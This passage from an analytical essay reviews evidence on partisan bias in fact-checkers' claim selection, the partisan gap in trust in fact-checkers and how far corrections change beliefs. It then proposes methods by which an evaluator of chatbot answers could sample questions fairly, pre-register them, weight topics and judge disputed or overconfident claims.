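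Their case against neutrality depends on the assumption that politicians adjust their statements to the risk of a check. Michele Bachmann, a Republican congresswoman, is a possible counterexample. According to Graves, PolitiFact gave her first 13 checked statements ratings of False or Pants on Fire, and 60% of her eventual 59 ratings fell in those categories. The early ratings may have made her more careful, but not enough to give her an ordinary record. The model also rules out the possibility that a checker picks weaker claims from one party and stronger claims from the other, as critics suspect PolitiFact does.

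Graves thinks the counts are still somewhat useful. Journalists favour statements that stand out, so he expects their ratings to catch flagrant disregard of established facts reasonably well but to be a poor guide to subtler dishonesty. He argues that critics who think fact-checkers ignore equally outrageous claims by Democrats should produce examples. MinnPost's writer set the same test and admitted that it would take a great deal of work.

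### Measuring falsehood without fact-checkers

Researchers can get round the problem with another measure of how much false material each side spreads. Mosleh (2024), in *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*, describes a study he and four colleagues published in *Nature*. They sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had posted about the 2020 presidential election, half with a Trump hashtag and half with a Biden hashtag, and looked at the news sites these users had linked to. Eight professional fact-checkers and politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the trustworthiness of 60 sites. By both sets of ratings, the Trump group shared four times as many links to low-quality sites.

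The lay ratings make it difficult to blame liberal fact-checkers for this result. Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* reports that the Trump group still shared far more low-quality links when the researchers used only the ratings from the Republicans among the 970 lay raters. The researchers found similar differences in seven other datasets from 2016 to 2023.

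But rating a site is a rough substitute for checking a claim, since untrustworthy sites publish some true stories and reputable ones make mistakes. The main sample also covers a single month, and people who post campaign hashtags are not typical voters. The study does not explain why the groups differed, and conservatives may have shared more links to untrustworthy sites because they saw more of them.

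Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, worked with individual posts instead. On X, as Twitter is now called, users can attach a note to a misleading post, and the platform displays the note only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. The researchers took 218,382 proposed notes in English from January 2023 to June 2024 and inferred each poster's party, mainly from the accounts the poster followed. Posts by Republicans attracted 60% of the proposed notes and 70% of those that raters found helpful, or 2.3 times as many helpful notes as posts by Democrats. (With other ways of inferring party, the ratio fell as low as 1.7.)

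Raters from both sides found 10.4% of notes on Republican posts helpful, against 6.8% of notes on Democratic posts. If Democrats had been writing unfair notes about Republicans, the notes on Republican posts should have been rated helpful less often. Republicans did not simply post more, either, since a random sample of 474,394 posts included more by Democrats.

Renault and colleagues' design still leaves room for selection, because note writers also choose what to look at. They compared how many posts each party made, not how many people saw them. If Republican posts reached more people on X, they would have attracted more notes even if both parties posted falsehoods at the same rate. Nobody knows how many false posts from either side escaped notice. Most people who post on X are also not politicians, so the ratio of 2.3 cannot simply replace the unknown rate of falsehood in Ostermeier's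 table.

Mosleh's study and the X data make it unlikely that fact-checkers' politics explain the whole imbalance. But neither covers how a fact-checking organisation chooses claims, so PolitiFact's selection could be slanted even if Republicans do say more false things.

### Looking for slant in the selection

In *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans*, Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2024) tested whether PolitiFact examined one party's politicians more often. They counted its checks of every member of Congress from 2018 to 2021, including the majority it never checked. After they adjusted for fame, leadership posts and the quality of the links that members shared, Republicans received 0.03 more checks a year than Democrats, a difference well within the range of chance. Congressional leaders received about two more a year than other members. A fifth of the members accounted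 for 90% of the checks, and Senator Bernie Sanders alone received more than all the members from 22 states combined.

This is good evidence that PolitiFact did not single out Republican members of Congress. It doesn't cover presidents, who attract a large share of fact-checkers' attention, or which of a member's statements PolitiFact chose to check. A checker could examine ten statements from each party but choose the worst ten from one and a fair mixture from the other.

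Louis-Sidois, in *Both Judge and Party?*, found partisan slant in which claims fact-checkers choose. He compared the six main general-interest fact-checkers in France, all of which belong to media outlets with political leanings. The fact-checkers were less likely to check politicians on their own side, and when they did, they were more likely to pick statements that turned out to be correct. These differences grew before elections. He obtained similar results for American fact-checkers. Because the fact-checkers all had the same politicians to choose from, the differences between left-leaning and right-leaning outlets cannot be explained by one side's politicians making more false statements. The comparison does not show which outlet, if any, selects fairly, and it would not detect a bias that all the outlets shared.

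India is a more extreme case. Singh, Masud and Chakraborty (2024), in *Independent fact-checking organizations exhibit a departure from political neutrality*, collected roughly 35,000 articles from three American and three Indian fact-checkers. Two of the six are conservative: Check Your Fact, which the Daily Caller owns, and OpIndia. They used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, to classify whether each article improved or harmed the image of the politicians and parties it mentioned. Each politician's or party's score is the number of positive portrayals minus the number of negative ones, divided by the total, so 0 means an even balance.

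The three American organisations all portrayed Republicans more negatively than Democrats, by a factor of about four at PolitiFact, six at Check Your Fact and seven at Snopes. Check Your Fact's conservative owner evidently did not reverse the pattern. In India the pattern varied by organisation. OpIndia was about 34 times as negative about the opposition Congress party as about the ruling BJP, while Alt News and Boom were somewhat harder on the BJP. The figure of 34 probably exaggerates the contrast, since a ratio becomes very large when the smaller number is close to zero. Still, the Indian organisations covered largely the same politicians and gave readers opposite impressions of them.

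Singh and colleagues treat any score other than zero as a departure from neutrality, which is too strict. By their standard, a fact-checker covering a politician who often said false things would be neutral only if its checks made him look good as often as bad. The scores also combine false statements by a politician with false rumours about him. They are more useful for comparing organisations within a country than for judging a single organisation.

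### Claims that nobody checked

The most direct way to study selection is to list false claims first, then see which ones fact-checkers covered. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (Wack, Duskin and Hodel, 2024) examines 135 false, misleading or unsupported rumours about the 2022 American midterm elections, which a group of academic organisations recorded on Twitter as they spread. Fact-checkers covered 63 of them (47%). They covered 59 of the 113 rumours promoted mainly by right-leaning users (52%), but only 4 of the 19 promoted mainly by left-leaning users (21%).

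Much of that gap, which looks like bias against the right, comes from the kinds of claims involved. Fact-checkers covered all nine rumours about statistically improbable results but only 6 of 32 about people being prevented from voting. They can check an improbable vote total against official records, but a voter's account of events at a polling station is much harder to confirm or refute. After Wack and colleagues allowed for such differences, they found little evidence that partisanship affected coverage. With only 19 left-leaning rumours, however, they could easily have missed a moderate effect. Their list also depends on what academics noticed and considered misleading, and a sceptical Republican might dispute those choices.

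A preference for claims that are easy to check can thus produce an unintended partisan imbalance. It may not serve readers well, either. How widely a rumour had spread did little to predict whether anyone checked it. The 63 rumours that were checked received 164 fact-checks, an average of 2.6 each, while 72 rumours received none. The researchers attribute this duplication partly to competition for readers. The first check typically appeared four days after the rumour, when 79% of the posts about it had already been published.

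Fact-checkers also seldom rate claims true. Wack and Warren analysed 115,952 verdicts in the FACTors dataset and found that only 8% were "true", or 11% with Mostly True included. Among organisations with at least 500 checks, the median share was 1.1%. The overall share fell from 13% in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024, partly because the mix of organisations changed. These percentages are approximate because the dataset's sorting is automated, but they are far too low to reflect how often public figures tell the truth.

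Wisconsin Watch, which answers questions from readers, was an exception, with 73.7% of its verdicts "true". Wack and Warren found a similar effect on X, where people can ask the chatbot Grok whether a post is accurate. Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 posts in their sample from early 2026, and judged 51.4% of them true. Grok makes mistakes, but a second AI system, Perplexity, agreed with about four in five of its verdicts in a smaller sample. People evidently doubt many true statements, and an arbiter who looks only for falsehoods will rarely help them.

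### What an AI evaluator can do differently

A fact-checker never sees everything a politician has said, but an AI evaluator sees every answer to its questions, right or wrong. Among the questions where an error would help Republicans, it can report how often the chatbot made one, and it can do the same for Democrats. A difference between the two rates then reflects how the chatbot answered those questions, not which answers the evaluator chose to check. Readers may still suspect bias in how the evaluator chose the questions.

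To answer it, the evaluator can publish a sampling frame, a list of everything it might have selected. For voting rules, the frame could be the 1,200 combinations of 50 states, 12 rules and two languages, from which the evaluator draws 300 at random. If it publishes the list first and takes its random numbers from a later public lottery, anyone can repeat the draw and confirm that nobody manipulated it. ISD's focus on states with changed or disputed rules was a good way to find errors, but neither that focus nor PolitiFact's news judgment can produce a general error rate.

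Fact-checkers could adopt part of this. Greene and colleagues suggest that they also check a random sample of members of Congress, spread across states and levels of seniority, and record which statements they considered and why they rejected some. A random sample of politicians' speech would be mostly dull, though, and a news organisation has to interest its readers, which an evaluator has less need to do.

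Registering the questions in advance makes it harder for an evaluator to run many questions and report only those that support its story. Publishing them early would let AI companies prepare for the test, so the evaluator can instead publish a digital fingerprint of the file containing them, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. After the test, the evaluator releases the file and outsiders check that the code matches. The file should also include the answer key and the rules for discarding questions. A dishonest evaluator could still register several files and reveal only the most convenient one, so a public register should list all of an evaluator's tests, including those it never reported.

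The frame can also come from questions that people actually ask. This would bring in true claims that users doubt, as it did for Wisconsin Watch, and make the error rate more relevant to users. But people who ask Grok for fact-checks lean Republican and people who ask Perplexity lean Democratic, according to research that Wack and Warren cite, so questions taken from only one of these services would reflect the political leanings of that service's users. Wack and Warren's software also classed 24% of the messages sent to Grok as rhetorical or as containing no question at all.

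Finally, the evaluator can report its results under several weightings. Imagine that chatbot X gets 10% of questions about voting rules wrong and 3% of questions about the economy, while chatbot Y gets 4% and 8% wrong. Their overall error rates depend on how much each topic counts:

| Weight on voting rules | Chatbot X | Chatbot Y |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.4% | 7.2% |
| 50% | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| 80% | 8.6% | 4.8% |

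X wins if topics are weighted by how often people ask about them and most questions are about the economy. Y wins if all topics count equally, and wins by a wide margin if the evaluator gives most weight to errors that could cause someone to lose their vote. An evaluator that published only one row could therefore favour either company, even if it judged every answer correctly.

Claims about partisan slant need especially large samples. A chatbot that gets 8% of 300 questions wrong makes 24 errors, and if 14 of them help one party and 10 help the other, chance could easily explain the difference. An evaluator would need roughly 200 errors, and therefore about 2,500 questions, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true 60–40 split.

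### Choices that remain political

Even with random sampling, evaluators must choose which questions go on the list they sample from. One evaluator might list questions about voter fraud and another questions about obstacles to voting, and both could then sample correctly. Limiting the list to questions with clear answers would not solve this, as the 2022 rumours showed, because the parties' concerns may not be equally easy to check. Mirrored questions, which put the same issue from each side's point of view, help with wording but not with the choice of issues.

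Setting the weights also involves value judgments. Someone has to decide whether a common error about inflation matters more than a rare one about a registration deadline, and whether each party's favourite subjects deserve equal space even if users ask about one party's far more often. They also have to decide whether to depart from a random sample of questions when an election is close and a particular rule is in dispute.

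An evaluator can at least choose the topics and their weights before it knows the results, and disclose who chose them. It could ask Republicans and Democrats to nominate topics and propose weights before it draws the claims, then publish the scores under each party's weights. If chatbot X ranks first under both, neither party can attribute the ranking to the other's priorities. If the rankings differ, readers can see which priorities changed the order.

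## How wide is the partisan gap in trust, and what does it affect?

Even an evaluator that chooses its questions fairly will have readers who assume it is biased, and in the United States more of them are likely to be Republicans. In early 2019 the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether fact-checkers tend to deal fairly with all sides or to favour one. Walker and Gottfried (2019), in *Republicans far more likely than Democrats to say fact-checkers tend to favor one side*, reported that 70% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats said fact-checkers favoured one side. Among Republicans, 28% considered them fair, compared with 69% of Democrats, a gap of 41 percentage points.

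Those answers are nearly eight years old. The newest survey to break down opinions of fact-checkers by party appears to be from January 2025, about a week after Meta announced that it would stop using fact-checkers in the United States. Boston University's *Across parties, Americans accept removal of false health info* (2025) reports that 73% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans found it acceptable for platforms to rely on independent fact-checking organisations when posts spread unverified public health information.

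That gap is only 18 points, but it doesn't show that Republicans view fact-checkers more favourably than they did in 2019. A Republican could think fact-checkers lean left and still want them to look into a rumour about vaccines. Opinions were much further apart in 2020, when Pew asked about social media companies labelling elected officials' posts as inaccurate or misleading. Roll Call's *Republicans dislike social media fact-checking, Democrats welcome it, survey says* (2020) reports that about 73% of Democrats approved and 71% of Republicans disapproved.

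Pew asks about news organisations more often. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (2026) covers a decade of answers from people who support or lean towards each party. These are the shares with at least some trust in information from national news organisations:

| Date | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | 70% | 83% | 13 points |
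| July 2019 | 64% | 86% | 22 points |
| June 2021 | 35% | 78% | 43 points |
| September 2024 | 40% | 78% | 38 points |
| September 2026 | 50% | 73% | 23 points |

The 2026 figures measure trust in news reports, so they can't update the 2019 figures on whether fact-checkers are fair. But they show that a partisan gap can triple in five years and then halve in the next five, although Pew changed its wording over the decade. A quarter of the narrowing since 2021 came from Democrats losing trust.

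Question wording alone can change the size of the partisan gap considerably. In 2025, Gallup asked how much confidence people had in the media to report the news "fully, accurately and fairly", and 8% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats said at least a fair amount, according to Fox News' *American trust in media reaches record low in new Gallup poll*. When Pew asked a milder question that September, 44% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats answered positively. Someone who thinks the news is usually accurate but unfair to conservatives could reasonably say yes to Pew and no to Gallup.

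### Why Republicans trust fact-checkers less

Republicans may trust fact-checkers less simply because of the verdicts. PolitiFact has given its harshest ratings mostly to Republicans, whatever the cause. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) found that, among the statements fact-checkers select from politicians of either party, the false ones favour the speaker's side more strongly than the true ones do. A False verdict therefore tends to reject a claim that helps the speaker's party, and Republican readers have seen this happen to their side more often.

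In a survey of 1,000 social media users, Cameron Martel and David Rand found that people further to the right trusted fact-checkers less. The partisan gap was larger among people who knew more about the news, reasoned more analytically and had better web skills, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024). Ignorance of fact-checking therefore doesn't seem to be the reason for the gap. Well-informed Republicans have probably seen more verdicts against their party, but they have also heard more complaints about fact-checkers from its leaders, and either could explain why the gap is larger among the well-informed.

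Changes in trust in federal agencies are better evidence of leaders' influence. AP-NORC (2026), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in the agencies' information rose from 26% in 2024 to 49% in 2026. Among Democrats it fell from 72% to 41%. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president in between. Few people can have checked the agencies' figures themselves, so most probably went by who was in charge and what their own side said about it. Some may have noticed real changes, since a new administration also changes what agencies publish.

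Republicans who strongly approved of Trump stood out for their distrust of journalists in 2018 and 2019, according to a Pew analysis of more than 50 surveys that Brewminate republished in 2026. They may have learned this distrust from Trump, or they may have liked him because he shared it.

Fact-checkers also inherit some distrust from the news media, to which many of them belong. In the 2019 survey, 89% of Republicans and 57% of Democrats told Pew that news organisations favour one side. The shares who said this of fact-checkers were 19 points lower among Republicans and 28 points lower among Democrats, so the partisan gap was wider for fact-checkers than for the news media. General distrust of the media could explain much of the Republican suspicion of fact-checkers, but evidently not the wider gap.

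Less familiar organisations may face a smaller partisan gap in trust. *I don't trust them* (2024) asked people about organisations that might flag false posts. Liberals and conservatives differed in their opinions of CNN and the World Health Organization, but not significantly in their opinions of Poynter, which runs the International Fact-Checking Network. However, many participants may never have heard of Poynter, and their opinions could divide along party lines once it ruled on something they cared about.

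Critics of fact-checkers often point to their politics. Only 19.8% of American journalists who identify with one of the two main parties are Republicans, according to *The Fake News Effect* (2020). The figure covers journalists in general, but fact-checkers who come from newsrooms probably lean the same way.

Audiences seem to notice who runs a newsroom. In October 2025 the new owner of CBS put Bari Weiss, a critic of liberal bias in mainstream news, in charge of its news division. Democrats' net trust in CBS (the share who trust it minus the share who don't) fell by 32 points in the year to the 2026 poll (YouGov, 2026), though the poll does not establish that Weiss was the reason. Journalists' politics cannot easily explain the trend in Pew's table, because newsrooms did not change enough between 2016 and 2021 to triple the gap. Perhaps Republicans cared less about journalists' politics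 until their leaders made it an issue.

Finally, people on both sides tend to see neutral coverage as hostile to them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. *The Fake News Effect* describes an experiment that isolates part of this tendency. Participants answered a factual question on a subject such as crime or immigration with a number they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. They then received a message that the real answer was higher or lower than their guess, and judged whether it came from a source that always told the truth or one that never did. Since they considered "higher" and "lower" equally likely to be true, the message gave them no information about the source. They were still more inclined to believe the source when its message suited their party.

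Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined many studies of how people judge headlines and also found a large partisan effect. People were 0.78 standard deviations more sceptical of news that was awkward for their own side. They found no evidence that people were worse at telling true from false in such news, and people seem to have set a higher bar for believing both true and false stories.

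This tendency affects Democrats too, so on its own it should make both parties suspicious. It produces a gap only if one side gets more unwelcome verdicts or has leaders who encourage the suspicion. The tendency also fits a YouGov (2025) poll of 52 news outlets, in which both parties had net trust in only 27% of them. Those trusted by both included the Weather Channel and several business publications, which seldom have reason to contradict either party.

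These explanations overlap too much for surveys to show how much of the gap each one accounts for. An arbiter can address concerns about its verdicts, its choice of questions and its staff. But the rapid changes in trust in federal agencies suggest that leaders can substantially raise or lower trust in an arbiter even if it reaches verdicts the same way as before.

### Belief can change without trust

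People who say they distrust fact-checkers still respond to their verdicts. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) combined 21 experiments involving a total of 14,133 Americans. Participants saw true and false headlines, and either rated their accuracy or said whether they would share them. A randomly chosen group saw fact-checkers' warnings on most of the false headlines, while the other participants saw no warnings.

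The warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% on average, and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Among the people who distrusted fact-checkers most, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%. The warnings therefore still worked for this group, but with less than half the average effect on belief and about two-thirds of the average effect on sharing. Martel and Rand measured reactions to headlines in an online survey, so the results may not apply to claims that people have believed for years.

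The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy lists several reasons why people might act on labels they say they distrust. Some Republicans who told a pollster that fact-checkers are biased may have been expressing party loyalty. Others may trust fact-checkers to judge a claim correctly but not to choose claims fairly, which would be reasonable, since slanted selection is hard to rule out. A warning may also prompt people to read a headline more carefully and notice for themselves that something is wrong.

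Corrections also work in other countries. *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (Porter and Wood, 2021) reports simultaneous experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Some participants were randomly assigned to see a false claim alone and others to see it with a fact-check. Across 22 fact-checks, the corrections lowered belief in the claims by 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, initiated the study, and it and other fact-checkers helped with the research, according to the GW Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics' *New International Study Shows Fact Checks Significantly Reduce Belief in Misinformation*. The results are good evidence that the effects of corrections can last, but weaker evidence on whether corrections change beliefs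 on both sides of a partisan divide like the American one.

The average effect is smaller in research on political claims. *Fact-Checking: A Meta-Analysis of What Works and for Whom* (Walter et al., 2020) pooled 30 studies with 20,963 participants and found an effect of 0.29 standard deviations. If beliefs follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a fact-check held more accurate beliefs than about 61% of those who did not. People's existing beliefs and ideology weakened the effect considerably. It was also weaker for campaign statements and for fact-checks that refuted only part of a claim or used a "truth scale" such as PolitiFact's.

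An arbiter of election claims should therefore expect an effect smaller than 0.29. Jay Van Bavel, a psychologist at New York University, told Scientific American that fact-checks don't work very well on subjects such as Brexit or an American election, partly because partisans don't want to believe things that make their party look bad. But Martel and Rand's labels did work on headlines that favoured one party or the other, so fact-checks on these subjects seem to have a weaker effect rather than none.

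Fact-checks and other common measures against misinformation can also make people more doubtful of true claims as well as false ones. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* reports this effect in experiments with about 2,000 people each in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. An arbiter that publishes almost nothing but False verdicts could therefore make its readers less gullible without making them much better informed. A test of its effects would need to include true claims too.

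### Votes and opinions of politicians

People who accept a factual correction seldom switch political sides. *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, by Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, reports two experiments run during the 2016 presidential campaign, using journalistic fact-checks of claims from Trump's convention speech and from a debate with Hillary Clinton. The fact-checks made people's factual beliefs more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, whose beliefs changed less. The fact-checks had no measurable effect on what people thought of Trump.

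His supporters had not necessarily ignored the information. A voter can learn that crime has fallen and still prefer the candidate who said it was rising, because they like his other policies or assume that all politicians exaggerate. Other experiments have also found little or no effect on attitudes towards the politician. A long run of False verdicts during a campaign might do more than one or two in a survey, but an arbiter should not promise that its work will make dishonest candidates lose.

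This may help an arbiter with a divided audience, because partisans would have a much stronger reason to reject a verdict if accepting it meant giving up a candidate. Chatbots could be different, since people may switch products more readily than parties.

### When readers know the fact-checker's politics

An arbiter could try to reassure both parties by appointing people whose politics are known. This would help if readers gave special weight to appointees who ruled against their own party, but it would backfire if readers dismissed every verdict from an appointee of the other party.

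*Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier experiments with conflicting results on whether a correction's source matters. In 2015, Berinsky found that people of any ideology were more willing to reject a political rumour when the correction came from an unlikely source, such as a politician whose party stood to gain from the rumour. In 2017, Swire and colleagues corrected false statements by Trump and attributed the corrections to Republicans, Democrats or a non-partisan fact-checking website. The source made little difference, except that Republicans who did not support Trump responded more to corrections from Republicans.

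Lee and colleagues varied only the politics of a fact-checker. They told some of their 216 American participants about a "Blue Fact-Checker" that leaned liberal and often labelled conservative politicians' statements false, and told others about a "Red Fact-Checker" with the opposite habits. Participants then rated the accuracy of six true and six false headlines on a scale from 1 to 7. The fact-checker's warnings appeared on the false ones, with the same text whichever colour it was. A third group saw no fact-checker. The average ratings of the false headlines were:

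| Who the false headline favoured | No fact-checker | Fact-checker from the reader's side | Fact-checker from the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader's side | 4.24 | 2.64 | 2.81 |
| The other side | 2.38 | 2.05 | 1.81 |

The top row is the more important test, because people most need correcting about falsehoods that suit them. Both fact-checkers greatly reduced belief in those headlines, and the small difference between them could easily be due to chance. Conservatives who read a false story that suited their side accepted correction from an openly liberal fact-checker about as readily as from a conservative one.

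In the bottom row, only the fact-checker from the other side had a statistically significant effect. Readers may have seen it as honest because it was ruling against its own side. When Lee and colleagues analyzed liberals and conservatives separately, they found the effect only among conservatives, who believed false pro-liberal headlines least after the Blue Fact-Checker had rejected them. Extra persuasion was least useful here because conservatives mostly disbelieved those headlines anyway.

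Neither fact-checker made anyone more confident of a falsehood. In 2010, Nyhan and Reifler reported that some conservatives who read a correction became more certain that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction, but later studies have rarely reproduced this backfire effect.

This was a small experiment with invented fact-checkers, and real fact-checkers on both the left and the right had already debunked all the false headlines. Readers might resist more if the evidence were weaker or their leaders were attacking the fact-checker by name. Because there was no neutral fact-checker for comparison, the experiment shows that a verdict can still have an effect when the fact-checker's political leaning is known, but not whether the leaning weakens that effect. Swire's experiment included a non-partisan source and found little difference, though it tested only statements by Trump.

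The kind of source may matter more than its party. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) describes the evidence as mixed, but cites an experiment in which labels from fact-checkers did more to discourage people from sharing false stories than labels from news media, the public or an AI system.

An arbiter therefore has little reason to reject a good candidate for having worked for a party, or to expect that hiring Republicans will by itself make Republican readers more responsive. The better reason to hire people with different politics is that they may catch errors and slanted questions that like-minded colleagues would miss. When a panel member with known Republican views confirms an error that favoured Republicans, the arbiter should make that visible, since doing so has no downside and may persuade a few more people.

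An arbiter should not present its panel as two party delegations. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026*, 39% of adults said they were very or extremely likely to consider information factual if it came from a non-partisan source, and only 12% if it came from someone they agreed with politically, though the experiment in *The Fake News Effect* suggests that people may underestimate how much they favour their own side. In the AP-NORC survey, 71% also said it was very or extremely important that the information come with an explanation of how it was gathered, which an arbiter can provide whatever its staff's politics.

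### Whether to try to close the gap

An arbiter should aim to be effective despite the partisan gap in stated trust, not to close the gap for its own sake, because it controls only some of the causes. The gap can also narrow for bad reasons. For national news, it narrowed partly because Democrats lost trust. An arbiter under pressure to equalise its approval ratings might balance its False verdicts between the parties instead of following the evidence.

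Distrust can still keep people from seeing verdicts, an effect that experiments on belief tend not to show. Martel and Rand's participants could not avoid the labels, but in their survey, trust in fact-checkers predicted whether people would choose to see labels at all. An evaluator that publishes its verdicts only on its own website may never reach the people who distrust it, even if those verdicts would have changed their minds. It would do better to put the verdicts where people already look for answers, such as search results or the chatbots themselves.

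Distrust also gives companies and politicians an excuse to drop an arbiter they find inconvenient. When Mark Zuckerberg ended Meta's American fact-checking programme, he said fact-checkers had been "too politically biased". Indicator notes that he provided no evidence for this.

For both reasons, an arbiter should track trust separately in each party and look for the cause when trust falls. If one party's supporters complain that the questions ignore a subject they care about, the arbiter can check whether they are right. But it has nothing to correct if a complaint follows a politician's speech and identifies no faulty verdict or missing topic.

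An arbiter can measure its effectiveness directly by showing a chatbot's wrong answer to a random half of a sample and the same answer with its verdict to the other half, then comparing how many people in each half believe the answer. The most important result is the one among supporters of the party that the verdict hurts. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect half the size of Walter and colleagues' average, the arbiter would need about 750 of these supporters in each half. It should run the same test with correct answers that it has marked as correct, to check that its verdicts don't just teach people to doubt everything.

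## What should an arbiter do with disputed questions?

A verdict can change the minds of readers who distrust the arbiter, but many political questions have no plain True or False answer. People disagree about them for different reasons, and the right response depends on the reason:

| Kind of dispute | Example | What the arbiter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Settled fact that a party or movement rejects | Whether humans evolved from earlier species | Mark a flat denial False and show the evidence |
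| Uncertain evidence | Whether a high minimum wage reduces employment | Judge whether the answer is more confident than the evidence allows |
| Ambiguous wording | "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" | Spell out each reading and give a verdict on each |
| Values | Whether higher pay for some workers would justify fewer jobs for others | Give no verdict on truth, but check any facts in the answer and whether the chatbot treats opposing views alike |

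The evolution, minimum wage and Everest examples come from Evans and colleagues. Powerful groups have a stake in both evolution and the minimum wage, but well-informed people still disagree about the evidence only for the minimum wage. Evans and colleagues mostly count a question as settled if the vast majority of people who investigate it thoroughly agree on the answer, however long that takes and whatever the wider public believes.

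An arbiter needs a test like this because otherwise any party could get an inconvenient fact classed as "uncertain" by objecting to it. People will still argue about the test, since someone has to decide who has investigated thoroughly, and voters who distrust universities may reject a list of professors. Where a court ruling or an official record answers the question, the arbiter should cite that instead.

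For ambiguous statements, Evans and colleagues suggest scoring the truth of each reading from 0 to 1 and weighting it by how likely listeners are to understand the statement that way. If 90% of listeners take "Everest is the biggest mountain" to mean that it is the tallest, which is true, and 10% take it to mean that it is the largest by volume, which is false, the statement scores 0.9.

This works less well when people interpret a claim differently, as Snopes and PolitiFact did with Ben Carson's remark about voter fraud. If half the audience hears a true claim and the other half a false one, the score is 0.5, and neither half can learn from a Half True rating whether the claim they heard was true. Rating each interpretation separately avoids this problem and might also reduce fact-checkers' disagreements over middling ratings.

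One sentence can also contain more than one kind of dispute. "The minimum wage destroys jobs, so Congress should leave it alone" combines an empirical claim with a recommendation that depends on values. Evans and colleagues would have evaluators split such statements and judge each claim in context. An arbiter could then call the claim about jobs overconfident without ruling on the recommendation.

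### Uscinski and Butler's case against fact-checkers

Critics accuse fact-checkers of ignoring these distinctions. Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as if it were one fact, and they rate predictions accurate or inaccurate before the events have happened.
2. These practices presuppose that facts are unambiguous and need no interpretation, so there can be no genuine political debate about them.
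3. Fact-checkers who think this way can see only lies, of greater or lesser degree, when a politician's claims conflict with the facts as they see them.
4. The examples of bad practice show that this view of political facts, which Uscinski and Butler call naive, is untenable.

A well-known pair of PolitiFact verdicts supports their complaint about predictions. IVN's *How reliable are fact check sources* reports that PolitiFact's Angie Holan rated Barack Obama's promise "If you like your health care plan, you can keep it" True in 2008 and made it the Lie of the Year in 2013. Congress had not yet passed a health care law in 2008, so Holan could check what Obama was proposing but not what would happen to people's insurance.

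Michelle Amazeen's reply, *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, challenges the evidence for the first premise. She argues that Uscinski and Butler selected examples in the same slanted way they criticised in others, because they drew on organisations that did not check facts regularly or consistently. She also argues that they generalised too far and gave no numbers to support some of their anecdotes. Her own study of campaign ads found that fact-checkers agreed nearly all the time, and she argues that fact-checkers have an important role as long as politicians engage in unambiguous deception.

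Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, answered that agreement among fact-checkers does not establish accuracy, because those who share a political bias would also agree. He added that Amazeen had ignored how verifiable facts differ from unverifiable claims about the future and from contestable claims about the causes of political, social and economic events.

Uscinski is right about agreement, but his suggestion that shared bias explains it looks weaker now that Allen and colleagues have found that politically balanced groups of lay people rated articles much as professionals did.

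The complaints in the first premise are also valid, but fact-checkers can address them. They can split a compound statement into separate claims. They can postpone a verdict on a prediction, or judge only whether the speaker was too sure of it. Evans and colleagues give the example of a weather forecast for a particular place and day next year, which evaluators can compare with the usual weather there.

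Uscinski's distinction between facts and causes is less useful. "Smoking causes cancer" is a claim about a cause, and the evidence for it is overwhelming. A simple total, such as the number of crimes in a city, can be contested if two agencies count differently. An arbiter should therefore look at the state of the evidence, whether or not the claim is about a cause.

The second premise is the weakest. A fact-checker can establish whether Pennsylvania counties may reject an undated ballot without believing that all political claims are so simple. Uscinski and Butler give fact-checkers good reason to stop rating claims True or False when they are too complex for it, but no reason to stop checking the rest.

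### Penalising overconfidence

For questions that evaluators cannot settle, Evans and colleagues propose judging how confident an answer is. The evaluator marks overconfident answers as negligent falsehoods and permits suitably cautious ones, whichever side they favour. Applied to the minimum wage, the rule gives these results:

| Chatbot's answer | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A high minimum wage does not reduce employment. | Negligent |
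| A high minimum wage reduces employment. | Negligent |
| Minimum wages seem to have little effect on employment in most places, but many people read the evidence differently. | Permitted |
| Minimum wages seem to cost many jobs, but many people read the evidence differently. | Permitted |
| After weighing all the evidence, I put the chance that a high minimum wage reduces employment at exactly 72%. | Negligent |
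| In a named survey, most economists said that a high minimum wage reduces employment. | True or False, depending on the survey |

The 72% answer expresses uncertainty, but it fails because it implies that no further evidence could change the estimate, so the user has no reason to look elsewhere. The survey answer is an ordinary factual claim. Evans and colleagues note that a chatbot can help people a great deal with an unsettled question by reporting such facts and summarising the arguments, as a knowledgeable journalist would.

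The rule suits an arbiter with a divided audience because the arbiter can apply the same test to a Democrat's favourite answer and a Republican's without ruling on the economics. It also limits the damage if the arbiter is mistaken. Evans and colleagues want evaluators to treat many verdicts as provisional and, where possible, to reverse a penalty if the statement turns out to be true.

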